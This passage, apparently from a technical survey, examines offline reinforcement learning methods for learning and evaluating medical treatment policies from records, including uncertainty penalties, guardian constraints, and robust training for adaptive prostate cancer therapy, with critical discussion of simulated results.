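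The method needs a lot of data. If an episode records 10 treatments and the new policy is twice as likely as the clinicians to choose each one, the episode gets a weight of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Two such episodes in a row get a combined weight of more than a million, so a few records can determine the result. OPEN rescales the weights to limit this, but its estimates can still vary a great deal when patients' responses change quickly.

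In the robot experiment, the records covered 2,000 episodes under a policy that mostly walked, and the task was to predict the next 200 under a policy that mostly ran. In the records, the running policy's value declined only slowly. It declined much faster after the switch, as OPEN had predicted from the records alone. The study ran 30 trials at each rate of change and also simulated four air ambulances that serve 34 zones and become slower with use. An estimate that ignored change became more biased as change became faster. OPEN was generally less biased than both this estimate and the earlier forecasting method, which allows only for drift.

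OPEN produces a forecast with no confidence interval. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* states that using OPEN unmodified in a safety-critical setting would be irresponsible. A hospital whose treatments change how patients respond later may therefore have to choose between a confidence interval based on the false assumption that responses stay the same and a better forecast whose reliability is unknown.

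### Changes that past data cannot reveal

All these methods work only if some pattern in past changes continues. A new pathogen or a sudden drug shortage may follow no earlier pattern. Chandak and colleagues note that if the environment can change arbitrarily, a policy's future value could be anywhere between the worst and best possible, whatever the records contain.

Assuming that changes are small helps less than one might expect. Suppose the rewards stay the same and the transition probabilities for any state and treatment change by at most $\varepsilon$ in total between episodes. The authors prove that a policy's value can then change by up to

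$$\frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

from one episode to the next, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 99, on a scale that runs from −100 to 100. Most illnesses are less sensitive than this, but the authors also construct a case in which the bound holds exactly. To rule out such cases, a forecaster has to assume something about how performance changes, and past data can support that assumption but not prove it.

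Some damage also stays invisible until it is complete. A motor may wear down without losing performance, then break, and a forecast based on past performance would not predict the failure. An organ with a large reserve capacity could fail in a similar way after months of treatment. The only protection is to measure the damage itself, if a suitable test exists.

In other cases the records show a change but not its cause. If a hospital moved every patient from drug A to drug B on the day it introduced a new nursing protocol, no amount of its own data could separate the two effects. The same problem arises when antibiotic use and resistance rise together in a single hospital, because nobody can observe the same years with fewer prescriptions. Hospitals that prescribed differently over the same period could provide a comparison if they were otherwise similar. But no hospital's past records can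 show how clinicians and patients will change their behaviour in response to a policy that nobody has used yet.

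## Keeping the policy within what the model knows

A model of how patients respond to treatment predicts well for the kinds of patients and treatments that are common in the records, and badly for others. An algorithm that searches the model for the best treatment often picks one whose results the model predicts badly, because those predictions are the most likely to be far too good. Researchers limit this in two main ways: they subtract a penalty from the scores of treatments whose results are uncertain, or they restrict how often simulated patients may enter conditions that the records don't cover.

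### Why the best-looking treatment is often overestimated

Suppose a model scores 25 treatments. Clinicians often used 24 of them, which each have a true value of 5, and the model's errors for these have a standard deviation of 0.2. The last treatment has a true value of 4, but clinicians rarely used it, so the model's error for it has a standard deviation of 2. The highest score among the 24 will typically be about 5.4, and the rare treatment has roughly a one in four chance of scoring higher. When it does, it scores 6.6 on average, although it is the worst of the 25. The model's errors average zero for every treatment, so the bias comes from picking the highest score.

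Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) warn in *MOPO* that a policy may exploit the regions where its model is inaccurate. Searching over more treatment sequences makes this worse, and a choice of five doses each month already gives about 244 million possible sequences over a year.

Yan and colleagues trained two sepsis treatment policies in a patient model without requiring either to stay near the records. Both policies almost never chose the same dose as the clinicians. From one four-hour window to the next, they changed the amount of fluid by about 76 and 258 times as much as clinicians did, respectively. The simulated courses were so unstable that Yan and colleagues reported no mortality estimate for either policy. The model predicted each patient's next state from the most similar recorded cases. This may explain the extreme doses, because even for an absurd dose, the model based its prediction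 on patients who had probably received ordinary ones.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimization, lowers each simulated reward according to how uncertain the model is:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

Here $u$ measures the uncertainty about what treatment $a$ does in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that uncertainty lowers the reward. Any ordinary learning method can then train a policy on the lowered rewards.

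Suppose treatment A has a predicted return of 10 with an uncertainty of 4, and treatment B has a predicted return of 8 with an uncertainty of 0.5. Treatment C has a predicted return of only 3, but clinicians have used it so often that its uncertainty is 0.1.

| $\lambda$ | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 3 | A |
| 1 | 6 | 7.5 | 2.9 | B |
| 20 | −70 | −2 | 1 | C |

Below $\lambda = 0.57$, the penalty is too small to stop the policy from choosing A despite the risk. Above $\lambda = 12.5$, the policy chooses C merely because it is familiar, even though C is almost certainly worse than B.

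If each true return lies within $u$ of its prediction, then A is worth between 6 and 14 and B between 7.5 and 8.5. At $\lambda = 1$ the score is the guaranteed minimum, so choosing B secures at least 7.5 but may forgo a much higher return, since A could be worth 14. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that choosing the highest lower bound limits the loss relative to the best option to $2u$, where $u$ is the uncertainty about that option, whereas choosing the highest prediction exposes the policy to the worst error among all the options. The records therefore need to cover the good treatments well, but they don't have to cover every bad one.

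With several decisions in a row, the penalty enters the Bellman equation at each step. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this form, here with a discount factor added:

$$\hat Q_t(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\, \hat V_{t+1}(s') - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

Later penalties lower the value of today's treatment. If the dialysis patient's dose rises for six months in a row, the penalty on the unfamiliar state at the end lowers the value of the first increase. Discounting weakens this effect, just as it reduces the weight of late harm.

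### From a guarantee to a tuning knob

Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised score can be a lower limit on the policy's real value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the model's error in the probability of any set of next states. A mistake in one transition can cost at most all the reward still to come, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. This gives

$$J(\pi) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right] \quad\text{with}\quad \lambda = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

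At $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda$ must be 99. The penalty for an error of two percentage points is then 1.98 a month, more than the highest possible monthly reward. A penalty that large would usually rule out all but the most heavily recorded care, so in practice researchers tune $\lambda$ to a smaller value and lose the guarantee.

The theory also assumes a valid limit on the model's error, but Yu and colleagues estimate that error by a rule of thumb. They use the spread that the networks in an ensemble predict for the next state, which includes chance variation. In the earlier haemoglobin example, this spread was the same for both patients, so both would get the same penalty, although the networks nearly agree about one patient and disagree widely about the other. Disagreement between the networks' average predictions is a better basis for the penalty.

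MOPO's original tests used benchmark control tasks, not patients. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) says that in practice MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance, even when the dataset contains it.

### POLAR: uncertainty for each history and treatment

*POLAR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed for medical decisions that divides a course of treatment into $K$ decisions and fits a separate transition model for each. The prediction depends on the patient's whole history $h_k$, so the predicted effect of a sixth dose increase can differ from that of a first.

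For each history and treatment, the method computes a number $\Gamma_k(h_k, a_k)$ that should exceed the model's error with high probability. In the linear version, the next state is a weighted sum of known features of the history and treatment, plus noise, and $\Gamma_k$ is large when the records contain few similar combinations. If the features simply mark which group a patient belongs to, four times as many patients in the group roughly halves $\Gamma_k$. A second version uses a Gaussian process, a flexible regression that reports its own uncertainty. The modified reward is

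$$\tilde r_k(h_k,a_k) = \hat r_k(h_k,a_k) - c_k\,\Gamma_k(h_k,a_k).$$

An actor-critic loop then improves the policy, which starts by choosing every treatment with equal probability. The critic calculates the value $Q$ of each treatment under the current policy, using the modified rewards. The actor multiplies each treatment's probability by $e^{\eta Q}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If treatments A and B have values of 6 and 7.5 and $\eta = 1$, the probability of B rises from 50% to 82% after one round and 95% after two.

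Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one, $\pi^\dagger$:

$$J(\pi^\dagger) - J(\hat\pi) \;\leq\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\dagger}\big[\Gamma_k(h_k,a_k)\big] + \text{optimisation error}.$$

The first term is the average uncertainty along the courses that the *best* policy would produce, with weights $b_k$ that depend on the size of the rewards and penalties. The second term shrinks with more rounds of training and a closer fit. The bound is useful only if clinicians sometimes treated patients as the best policy would, an assumption called partial coverage. If the best treatment never appears in the records, its $\Gamma_k$ stays large and the policy may miss it.

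For the linear version, the number of patients needed for a given accuracy grows with $K^4$, ignoring logarithms. Going from 3 decisions to 12 multiplies that number by 256. The paper also shows that, in the worst case, no other method could do substantially better on this class of problems, so guarantees about harm that appears after many decisions can require very large numbers of patients.

Their simulations had three decisions, two treatments and two measurements per patient, and they varied how often the recorded clinicians chose the best treatment. When clinicians chose it 95% of the time, the records held few examples of the alternative, and at every sample size, all the penalties they tried worked better than no penalty. When clinicians chose it only 55% of the time, both treatments were well covered, so small penalties or none worked best and large ones did harm. At 75% with 200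 patients, $c = 50$ worked best, and both 0 and 100 did worse. With many thousands of patients, the choice of $c$ hardly mattered.

POLAR also outperformed MOPO, but the simulated patients responded differently at each stage, which favours a method that fits each stage separately.

Zhang and colleagues then used intensive-care records of 16,265 patients with sepsis. They considered the first three decisions, with 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and rewarded low organ failure scores. They estimated each policy's value by reweighting past records. Penalties of 5, 10 and 20 beat no penalty, and 20 did best, but a penalty of 50 was too large. However, the theorem requires a penalty $c_k$ equal to the largest reward still possible. The organ failure score runs from 0 to 24, so on its usual scale the penalty would have to be 72 at the first decision and 24 at the last. The theorem therefore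 does not cover the penalty that did best. Three decisions are also far too few to reveal a delayed side effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more computation as the number of decisions grows, and that it assumes all patients reach decision points at the same times.

### Familiar treatments, unfamiliar states

Conservative Q-learning applies pessimism without a patient model. While fitting $Q$ to the recorded visits, it adds the term

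$$\alpha\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big),$$

where $\mu$ favours treatments with high estimated values. Minimising this term pushes those values down and pulls up the values of treatments that clinicians chose. Every state $s$ in the calculation comes from the records, which is the source of Yan and colleagues' objection that the method leaves later states uncontrolled.

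Their method, Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning, which Yan and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, adds a "guardian". This is a classifier $\hat g(s,a)$ that equals 0 if a combination of state and treatment lies within the well-recorded region and 1 if it lies outside. In practice, they estimate how densely the recorded combinations are packed and draw the boundary so that a chosen small share of them falls outside. The policy must then solve

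$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat g(s_t,a_t)\Big] \leq \bar c_g .$$

The sum covers the whole simulated course, so a familiar treatment that leads to an unfamiliar state counts against the policy when the patient reaches that state. With a limit $\bar c_g$ of 0.05 and $\gamma = 0.99$, at most $0.05/0.99^{20}$, or about 6%, of simulated patients can leave the region within 20 steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the same limit would allow up to 41%, which is why the paper recommends a high discount factor.

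Similar constraints cover physiology. One penalises oxygen saturation below 92%, and another urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. They are there because a treatment can be common in the records and still unsafe.

The guarantee says that, with high probability, a policy trained under slightly stricter limits will meet the real limits and come close to the best policy that does. How close depends on the error of the patient model, which includes the factor

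$$h^{\zeta} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N h^{2n+m}}}.$$

$N$ is the number of records, $h$ is the width over which the model averages similar patients, $\zeta$ reflects how smoothly outcomes vary, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. With $n = 13$ measurements and $m = 2$ drugs, the exponent on $h$ is 28. Halving $h$ to compare more similar patients would therefore require $2^{28}$ (about 268 million) times as many records to keep the second part the same. The theorem shows that the error eventually vanishes, but it gives no useful limit on the error for a dataset of 18,923 intensive-care stays. The tested version also replaced the proof's guardian and transition estimate with simpler approximations.

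### What the sepsis test measured

Yan and colleagues trained policies on those stays to choose doses every four hours, with a reward that rose as organ failure lessened. In the table below, agreement is the share of decisions in which a policy's dose was close to the clinicians'.

| Policy | Agreement | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 6.32% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.9% | 4.86% |
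| Conservative Q-learning with guardian | 90.9% | 5.53% |
| Model-based, physiological limits only | about 0% | not available |
| Model-based, guardian only | 57.1% | 2.32% |
| Model-based, guardian and physiological limits | 54.9% | 1.38% |

The last policy's estimated mortality is 78% below the clinicians', and its total reward is 51% higher. The policy also cut the number of states with low oxygen by about half and the number with low urine output by about a fifth. The guardian clearly improved the model-based policies, which were unusable without it. It raised estimated mortality for conservative Q-learning, although the paper's text describes it as lowering these estimates.

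The 1.38% death rate comes from a simulation, not from observed deaths. Each simulated patient started in the recorded state of a test patient, the policy chose the doses, and each next state was taken from similar cases in the records. The rate is the share of simulated patients who reached a state of death. The model-based policies were trained in the same kind of simulator, so if similar-looking cases misrepresent what a dose would do, a policy can learn to exploit the error in training and be rewarded for it again in the test. The guardian reduces errors due to sparse data, but neither the guardian nor the test would reveal an error that both simulators share where records are plentiful. The drop from 6.32% to 1.38% is so large that researchers should test it in a different kind of model before treating it as an estimate of lives saved.

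The policies learned by conservative Q-learning, with and without the guardian, had fewer low-oxygen states than the clinicians but more states with low urine output. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because oxygen responds quickly to treatment, while urine output depends on slower effects of fluids and circulation that are hard to capture without a patient model.

### When every treatment is uncertain

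Pessimism can steer the policy away from uncertain treatments only if the model is fairly certain about the effects of at least one other treatment. For an out-of-distribution patient, who most needs this protection, the model may be uncertain about all of them. Suppose it predicts returns of 10, 9 and 8 for three treatments, each with an uncertainty of 6. At $\lambda = 1$ the penalized scores are 4, 3 and 2, so the ranking is unchanged and the top-ranked treatment may still be dangerous.

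POLAR's linear version caps $\Gamma_k$ at 2, the largest possible distance between two probability distributions on the scale it uses. If a patient is so unusual that every treatment reaches the cap, every treatment's score drops by the same amount, and the immediate ranking again depends on the unreliable predictions.

A guardian has a related limitation, because a patient who arrives outside the recorded region is outside it under any treatment. The constraint doesn't prevent this, since it applies to the average over all patients. If one patient in a thousand spends all 20 steps outside the region, the average discounted total rises by only 0.018, well within a limit of 0.05. A hospital would have to check the uncertainty for each patient and set a level above which the policy makes no recommendation.

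### Repeating the clinicians' mistakes

Keeping a policy close to the recorded care makes sense if that care was good. Nambiar and colleagues tested conservative Q-learning on 1.3 million visits by patients with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. When HbA1c was above the 7% target, clinicians left treatment unchanged at 51.2% of visits, possibly for lack of time or expertise. They intensified it at 40.3% of visits, and the policy with the strongest penalty did so at only 37.8%, so it had learned the clinicians' inertia as well as their caution. Reducing the penalty weight $\alpha$ from 1.0 to 0.1 raised the policy's intensification rate to 57.5%.

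The main remedy was to resample the records so that rare treatments appeared more often in training, without changing what followed each treatment. One version intensified treatment at 76.1% of such visits. It also broke a safety rule more often than clinicians did. The rule bans starting sulphonylureas, a class of glucose-lowering drugs, in patients over 70, and this version followed it in 93.1% of cases, compared with 98.1% for clinicians. More intensification is not necessarily better. An HbA1c of 7.4% counts as too high here, but it was within the target range of ACCORD's standard group, in which fewer patients died.

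Yan and colleagues reply that clinicians' individual decisions are mostly safe even if their long-term strategies are not the best. A guarded policy can improve on copying clinicians by combining familiar steps into a better sequence. It still can't use a dose that clinicians almost never gave, and Yan and colleagues accept that their method may miss innovative treatments.

A more radical answer is to drop the penalty. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, describe a choice between two options, one with a known success rate of 50% and one that never appears in the data. A large enough penalty makes the policy always choose the known option. Their Bayesian method instead trains the policy to do well on average across many plausible models, so it tries the unknown option briefly before settling on one. If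 it tried the unknown option in ten of a hundred choices, it would lose about 3 successes if that option's true success rate was 20%, but could gain nearly 30 by switching to it if the rate was 80%.

Without a penalty, inflated values become a problem again. Ni and colleagues reduce the inflation by simulating much further ahead. A simulation of $H$ steps ends with an estimate of all later value. This estimate is the part most prone to inflation, and it has a weight of $\gamma^H$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that weight is 90% after 10 steps and 13% after 200. Their simulations often ran for 64 to 512 steps and stopped early when the model became too uncertain. Across 33 benchmark datasets, none of them medical, the method performed about as well as leading pessimistic methods, with its best results on poor-quality data.

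In medicine, trying the unknown option means experimenting on patients. For a drug that acts within days and wears off as quickly, this may differ little from what doctors ordinarily do when they try one tablet and then another. But if a drug caused strokes in month 20, ten brief trials would not detect them, and the policy would settle on the drug because its early results were good.

### Well recorded and still wrong

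Neither the penalty nor the guardian protects against hidden confounding. In the earlier example with hidden shock, the drug looked harmful although it lowered the risk of death. More records of the same kind would make the uncertainty penalty negligible, and both giving and withholding the drug would lie well inside the recorded region. A pessimistic policy would therefore withhold the drug from everyone, and more patients would die.

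Zhang and colleagues assume that clinicians' choices depend only on the recorded history, which rules out the problem. Yan and colleagues list several limitations, including the four-hour windows and the reliance on a single hospital system, but not this one. It may matter a good deal in their test, because the 13 measurements in their patient state include neither blood pressure nor lactate, although one of the two treatments is a drug for raising blood pressure. Two patients with the same state in the model may therefore have received different doses because one of them was in shock.

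## Training for patients who differ from those in the data

Pessimism and guardians protect patients by keeping treatment close to recorded care, but this does little for a patient who responds unlike anyone in the records. If researchers can describe how such patients might respond, they can simulate them and train a policy on the simulations. The policy can then use a new patient's first few visits to identify similar simulated patients.

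### A hidden context for each patient

Two dialysis patients can have the same haemoglobin, dose and weight and still respond differently to the next dose, because one patient's bone marrow is less sensitive to the drug. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, call such a fixed, unobserved influence the *context*. A contextual Markov decision process has one set of states $\mathcal{S}$, one set of treatments $\mathcal{A}$ and a set of possible contexts. Each context $c$ has its own decision process,

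$$\mathcal{M}(c) = \big(\mathcal{S},\ \mathcal{A},\ T^{c}(s' \mid s, a),\ r^{c},\ d_0^{c}\big).$$

All patients have the same kind of chart and can receive the same drugs, but the transition $T^c$ depends on the patient's context $c$. This context stays the same throughout treatment, whereas the section on non-stationary dynamics covers responses that change during treatment.

Fitting a separate model to every patient would leave too little data for each. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) points out that if all patients are pooled instead, most of the data may be irrelevant to the patient at hand. Hidden-parameter models compromise by describing each patient with a few numbers and learning everything else from all patients together. With 195 dialysis patients followed for a year, the shared part of the model would be learned from 2,340 patient-months, and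 each patient's own 12 months would only have to determine one or two numbers.

*Transfer Learning Across Patient Variations with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Killian, Konidaris and Doshi-Velez, 2016) adapted this approach to HIV treatment. The original version needed training data in which every individual passed through every part of the state space. Researchers can collect such data from a robot by moving it to any starting position, but they can't put a patient through every stage of an illness.

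### Working out the context from the history

Suppose 80% of dialysis patients respond normally and 20% respond poorly. A full dose brings a normal responder into range by the next month with a probability of 70%, and a poor responder with a probability of 20%. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c) \prod_{k<t} T^{c}(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k).$$

The probability that the patient is a poor responder rises from 20% to 40% after one month out of range, to 64% after a second, and to 83% after a third. The chart may look the same each month, so a policy that uses only the current state will keep raising the dose, while one that uses the whole history can stop.

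Most learned policies don't calculate these probabilities explicitly. A recurrent neural network updates an internal summary of the history at every visit, and training adjusts that summary until it leads to good decisions.

Hallak and colleagues note that every new course of treatment involves some loss until the policy has identified the context. If a course is too short for that, they suggest planning for the worst of the possible contexts.

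### The average patient or the worst plausible one

Researchers can train for the average over an assumed population $\mathcal{D}$ or for the worst case in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[J(\pi; c)\big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\pi\ \min_{c \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi; c).$$

Suppose treatment A controls a cancer for 20 months in ordinary patients but only 4 months in a rare type of patient that makes up 5% of the population. Treatment B controls it for 15 months in ordinary patients and 12 months in the rare type. A has the better average, 19.2 months against 14.85, but B has the better worst case, 12 months against 4. Out of every 20 patients, choosing B over A for everyone means 19 lose 5 months of control each and one gains 8. If the policy could identify the rare type early, it could give most patients the treatment that works better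 for them, so much of the conflict between the average and the worst case comes from not knowing each patient's type.

### How continuous treatment helps resistant cells

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of training to metastatic prostate cancer that keeps growing after doctors have suppressed testosterone. The drug abiraterone blocks the remaining testosterone production, including the tumour's own, but some cancer cells resist the drug because they don't need testosterone.

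The study models the number of sensitive cells $S$ and resistant cells $R$ on each day:

$$\frac{dS}{d\tau} = r_S\, S\left(1 - \frac{S + R}{\kappa(1 - \lambda u)}\right), \qquad \frac{dR}{d\tau} = r_R\, R\left(1 - \frac{\alpha S + R}{\kappa}\right).$$

Here $u$ is 1 on treatment and 0 off it. The capacity $\kappa$ is the largest number of cells the body can support, set at 10,000 in arbitrary units. Treatment cuts the sensitive cells' capacity by $\lambda = 95\%$, to 500. The growth rates $r_S$ and $r_R$ are about 2.1% and 1.2% a day, and the factor $\beta$ scales both. The competition parameter $\alpha = 6$ means each sensitive cell holds back the resistant cells as much as six resistant cells would.

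In a tumour with 5,000 sensitive cells and 100 resistant ones, $(\alpha S + R)/\kappa$ is 3.01 before treatment, so the resistant cells decline by about 2.4% a day. After roughly 12 days of abiraterone, only about 1,650 sensitive cells remain, the ratio drops below 1, and the resistant cells start to grow. The tumour as a whole is still shrinking, so blood tests look good. If treatment continues, the sensitive cells eventually die out and the resistant ones grow without competition. Oncologists call this competitive release, and it is a delayed side effect of the decision to keep treating.

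### AT50 and its pilot trial

Adaptive therapy pauses treatment to keep some drug-sensitive cancer cells alive. In the best-known version, AT50, doctors measure prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that roughly tracks the amount of cancer. They stop abiraterone when PSA falls below half its pretreatment level and restart it when PSA returns to the full pretreatment level.

*Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) reported early results for 11 patients, 10 of whom had stable cycles of tumour shrinkage and regrowth. The final report, *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022), compared 17 patients on adaptive treatment with 16 who took abiraterone continuously. Median time to progression on scans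 was 33.5 months in the adaptive group and 14.3 months in the continuous group. Median survival was 58.5 months in the adaptive group and 31.3 months in the continuous group. The adaptive group spent 46% of the trial off abiraterone.

These results come from real patients, but the trial was small and not randomised. The comparison patients met the same entry requirements and had chosen standard treatment at the same hospital, so the groups may have differed in unrecorded ways. *Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty* (Browning, Crossley and colleagues, 2026) reports that results from the first fully randomised trial are due in 2027.

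The pilot also showed how uncertain the patient model was. Before the trial, its designers assumed a competition parameter of about 2, but fitting the model to the trial data gave 6. At 2, the resistant cells stop growing during breaks but don't decline, so the treatment eventually fails, whereas at 6 they decline with each break and the cycles could in theory continue indefinitely. In a simulation with 0.8, adaptive therapy failed. Whether pausing works therefore depends largely on this parameter, which the researchers estimated from the PSA records of a few dozen men.

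### A policy that uses the whole PSA history

Xie and colleagues define each patient's context as four numbers: the starting count of sensitive cells, the starting count of resistant cells, $\alpha$, and $\beta$. The policy's only input is PSA relative to its starting value. Every 28 days, for up to 65 months, the policy decides whether to give abiraterone. It must treat at the first visit and whenever PSA is at or above the starting value.

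The researchers trained a recurrent network on about a million simulated patients. They created each one by taking the estimated cell counts of one of 32 real patients and varying them at random, with $\alpha$ fixed at 6 and $\beta$ at 8. They then tested it on 1,000 new simulated patients:

| Policy | Mean progression-free months | Harm rate | Benefit rate | Months on drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
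| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | – | – | 100% |
| AT50 | 29.58 | 28.4% | 54.0% | 28.7% |
| Learned policy | 50.35 | 0.2% | 91.9% | 30.3% |

A patient counts as harmed if the cancer progresses more than three months earlier than it would in the same simulated patient under continuous treatment, and as benefiting if it progresses more than three months later. The simulation is deterministic, so both outcomes can be calculated for each simulated patient. Most harm rates are harder to determine because they depend on how a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are correlated, which cannot be known. All of the study's comparisons of learned policies are simulated, using a model fitted to 32 patients.

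AT50's harm rate is surprising, because simulations in the trial's final report predicted that every patient on continuous treatment would have done better with adaptive therapy. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition of progression. Xie and colleagues count progression as soon as the tumour is 20% above its starting size at a monthly visit, even if the patient is off the drug. Suppose a tumour that started at 5,000 cells has grown back to just under 5,000 at a visit. AT50 waits another month, the tumour grows by about 28%, and the patient counts as having progressed, although the drug might still work. In the pilot, patients whose cancer progressed during a break could restart abiraterone and later return to the cycles.

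When Xie and colleagues counted only growth during treatment, AT50 reached 52.60 months. The learned policy reached 53.79, as did a rule that gave the drug only when the protocol required it. This cuts the learned policy's advantage over AT50 from about 21 months to about one. The stricter definition, which also counts growth off the drug, is defensible because a tumour that has grown by 20% may be dangerous either way. But most of the policy's advantage seems to come from restarting treatment before the tumour gets that large. Xie and colleagues didn't test a version of AT50 that restarts earlier, and it might achieve much of the same gain without machine learning.

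AT50 was riskiest for patients with the lowest share of resistant cells. It harmed 39.9% of patients in the third with the lowest share and 10.8% in the third with the highest. Patients with few resistant cells do relatively well on continuous treatment, so they have more to lose if the tumour grows too much during a break.

### When the blood test is wrong

Xie and colleagues then added a random error of up to about 20% to each PSA reading. AT50 fell to 16.46 months, barely better than continuous treatment, and its harm rate rose to 43.8%. The learned policy fell to 32.96 months, with a harm rate of 14.4%. An error this large is especially damaging because a tumour 20% above its starting size can give a reading slightly below the starting PSA. AT50 then delays treatment until the patient has already progressed.

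A policy trained with these errors averaged 44.49 months and harmed 2.0% of patients. When measurements were perfect, the same policy averaged 45.94 months, about four months less than the policy trained without errors.

The test may be too easy because it draws a new error every month. A policy that remembers several readings can average out such errors, but not an error that keeps PSA too low for months. Browning and colleagues include persistent errors in their model, which they fitted to the records of 85 men on intermittent hormone treatment. In one simulated example, PSA stayed about 20% too low for several months while the tumour didn't change.

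Their study also raises a possible harm that progression-free time omits. Adaptive therapy deliberately maintains a larger tumour, which has more opportunity to spread. They assume a rate of spread proportional to the tumour's surface area, or

$$\omega\,(n/K)^{2/3},$$

where $n$ is the tumour's size, $K$ the largest size it can reach and $\omega$ the rate at that size. Under this assumption, a tumour kept at 75% of its starting size spreads almost four times as fast as one reduced to 10%. In their simulations, adaptive therapy delayed progression in the patients whom the model expected to progress eventually, but it could do worse than continuous treatment once they also counted the risk of spread.

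### A game against the patient's parameters

To prepare for patients whose parameters differ from the fitted ones, Xie and colleagues train the policy against an adversary, a second network that tries to make the treatment fail:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_\sigma\ J(\pi, \sigma; \mathcal{D}).$$

The adversary $\sigma$ can choose among 32 pairs of values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which the researchers drew at random. $\alpha$ ranges from about 2 to 18, and $\beta$ from about 6 to 10. Each month, the adversary picks the pair with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the simulator draws one at random. At $\rho = 0.25$, the adversary picks the pair in about 16 of the 65 months. Training alternates between four updates of the adversary and one of the policy.

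The table compares the policy trained without an adversary (standard) with one trained at $\rho = 0.25$ (robust). It gives mean progression-free months, with harm rates in brackets.

| Test | Standard | Robust | AT50 | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted parameters | 50.35 (0.2%) | 48.77 (0.0%) | 29.58 (28.4%) | 15.81 |
| Random changes, $\rho = 0$ | 45.74 (8.9%) | 53.31 (1.0%) | 19.04 (44.4%) | 16.11 |
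| Adversary, $\rho = 0.25$ | 39.12 (12.2%) | 46.57 (1.3%) | 17.92 (45.9%) | 15.68 |
| Adversary, $\rho = 1$ | 17.46 (29.1%) | 23.26 (0.6%) | 11.65 (65.1%) | 12.72 |

Robust training loses about a month and a half when the fitted parameters are right and gains more than seven months when the adversary controls a quarter of the months. The harm rates for different policies aren't fully comparable when $\rho$ is above zero, because each policy is tested against its own adversary. That adversary also sets the parameters for the continuous-treatment comparison.

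The robust policy had also trained on the same 32 pairs of parameters. With 32 new pairs and $\rho = 1$, its lead over the standard policy shrinks from 5.8 months to 1.9. At lower values of $\rho$, most of the lead remains. The researchers didn't train a policy with random monthly changes and no adversary, so some of the gain may come from more varied training patients rather than from the adversary.

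Making a policy robust to one problem only partly protects it against another. With errors in PSA, the robust policy averaged 38.65 months, better than the standard policy but almost six months less than the policy trained for those errors. The study reports no policy trained for both problems.

### Judging a treatment by several causal models

More PSA records could narrow the range of plausible values for $\alpha$, but they would not resolve hidden confounding. *Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Saghafian, 2023) addresses this problem by evaluating each policy under a "cloud" of causal models that make different assumptions about the hidden confounders.

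One example is diabetes that develops after a kidney transplant. Doctors give high doses of an immunosuppressant, often tacrolimus, to prevent rejection. The high doses raise the risk of diabetes, which doctors may then treat with insulin. Earlier treatment can also change the hidden influences.

If $J_m(\pi)$ is the policy's value under model $m$, its score is

$$w\,\min_m J_m(\pi) + (1-w)\,\max_m J_m(\pi).$$

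The weight $w$ sets how much the worst model counts. In the example of treatments A and B, A now gives 4 or 20 months and B gives 12 or 15, depending on which of two models describes the patients, and doctors don't know which one does. At $w = 1$ only the worst case counts, so the rule chooses B. At $w = 0.3$, A scores 15.2 and B 14.1, so it chooses A. The choice switches from A to B when $w$ rises above about 0.38. Saghafian suggests that $w$ could reflect a doctor's own attitude to uncertainty. Two doctors could then get different recommendations for the same patient, and a hospital would need to decide whether that is acceptable.

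Saghafian tested two learning methods on more than 63,000 observations of transplant patients at the Mayo Clinic. Using these past records, he estimated that one method would improve on actual practice by 10 to 42% and the other by 10 to 32%, depending on $w$. In simulations, both methods came within 0.6% of a decision-maker who knew the true model and its best policy. The smallest losses occurred at intermediate values of $w$, which supports his argument that planning only for the worst case is usually too cautious. Neither method protects patients if every model in the cloud is wrong about something important.

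### Insulin policies on unseen virtual patients

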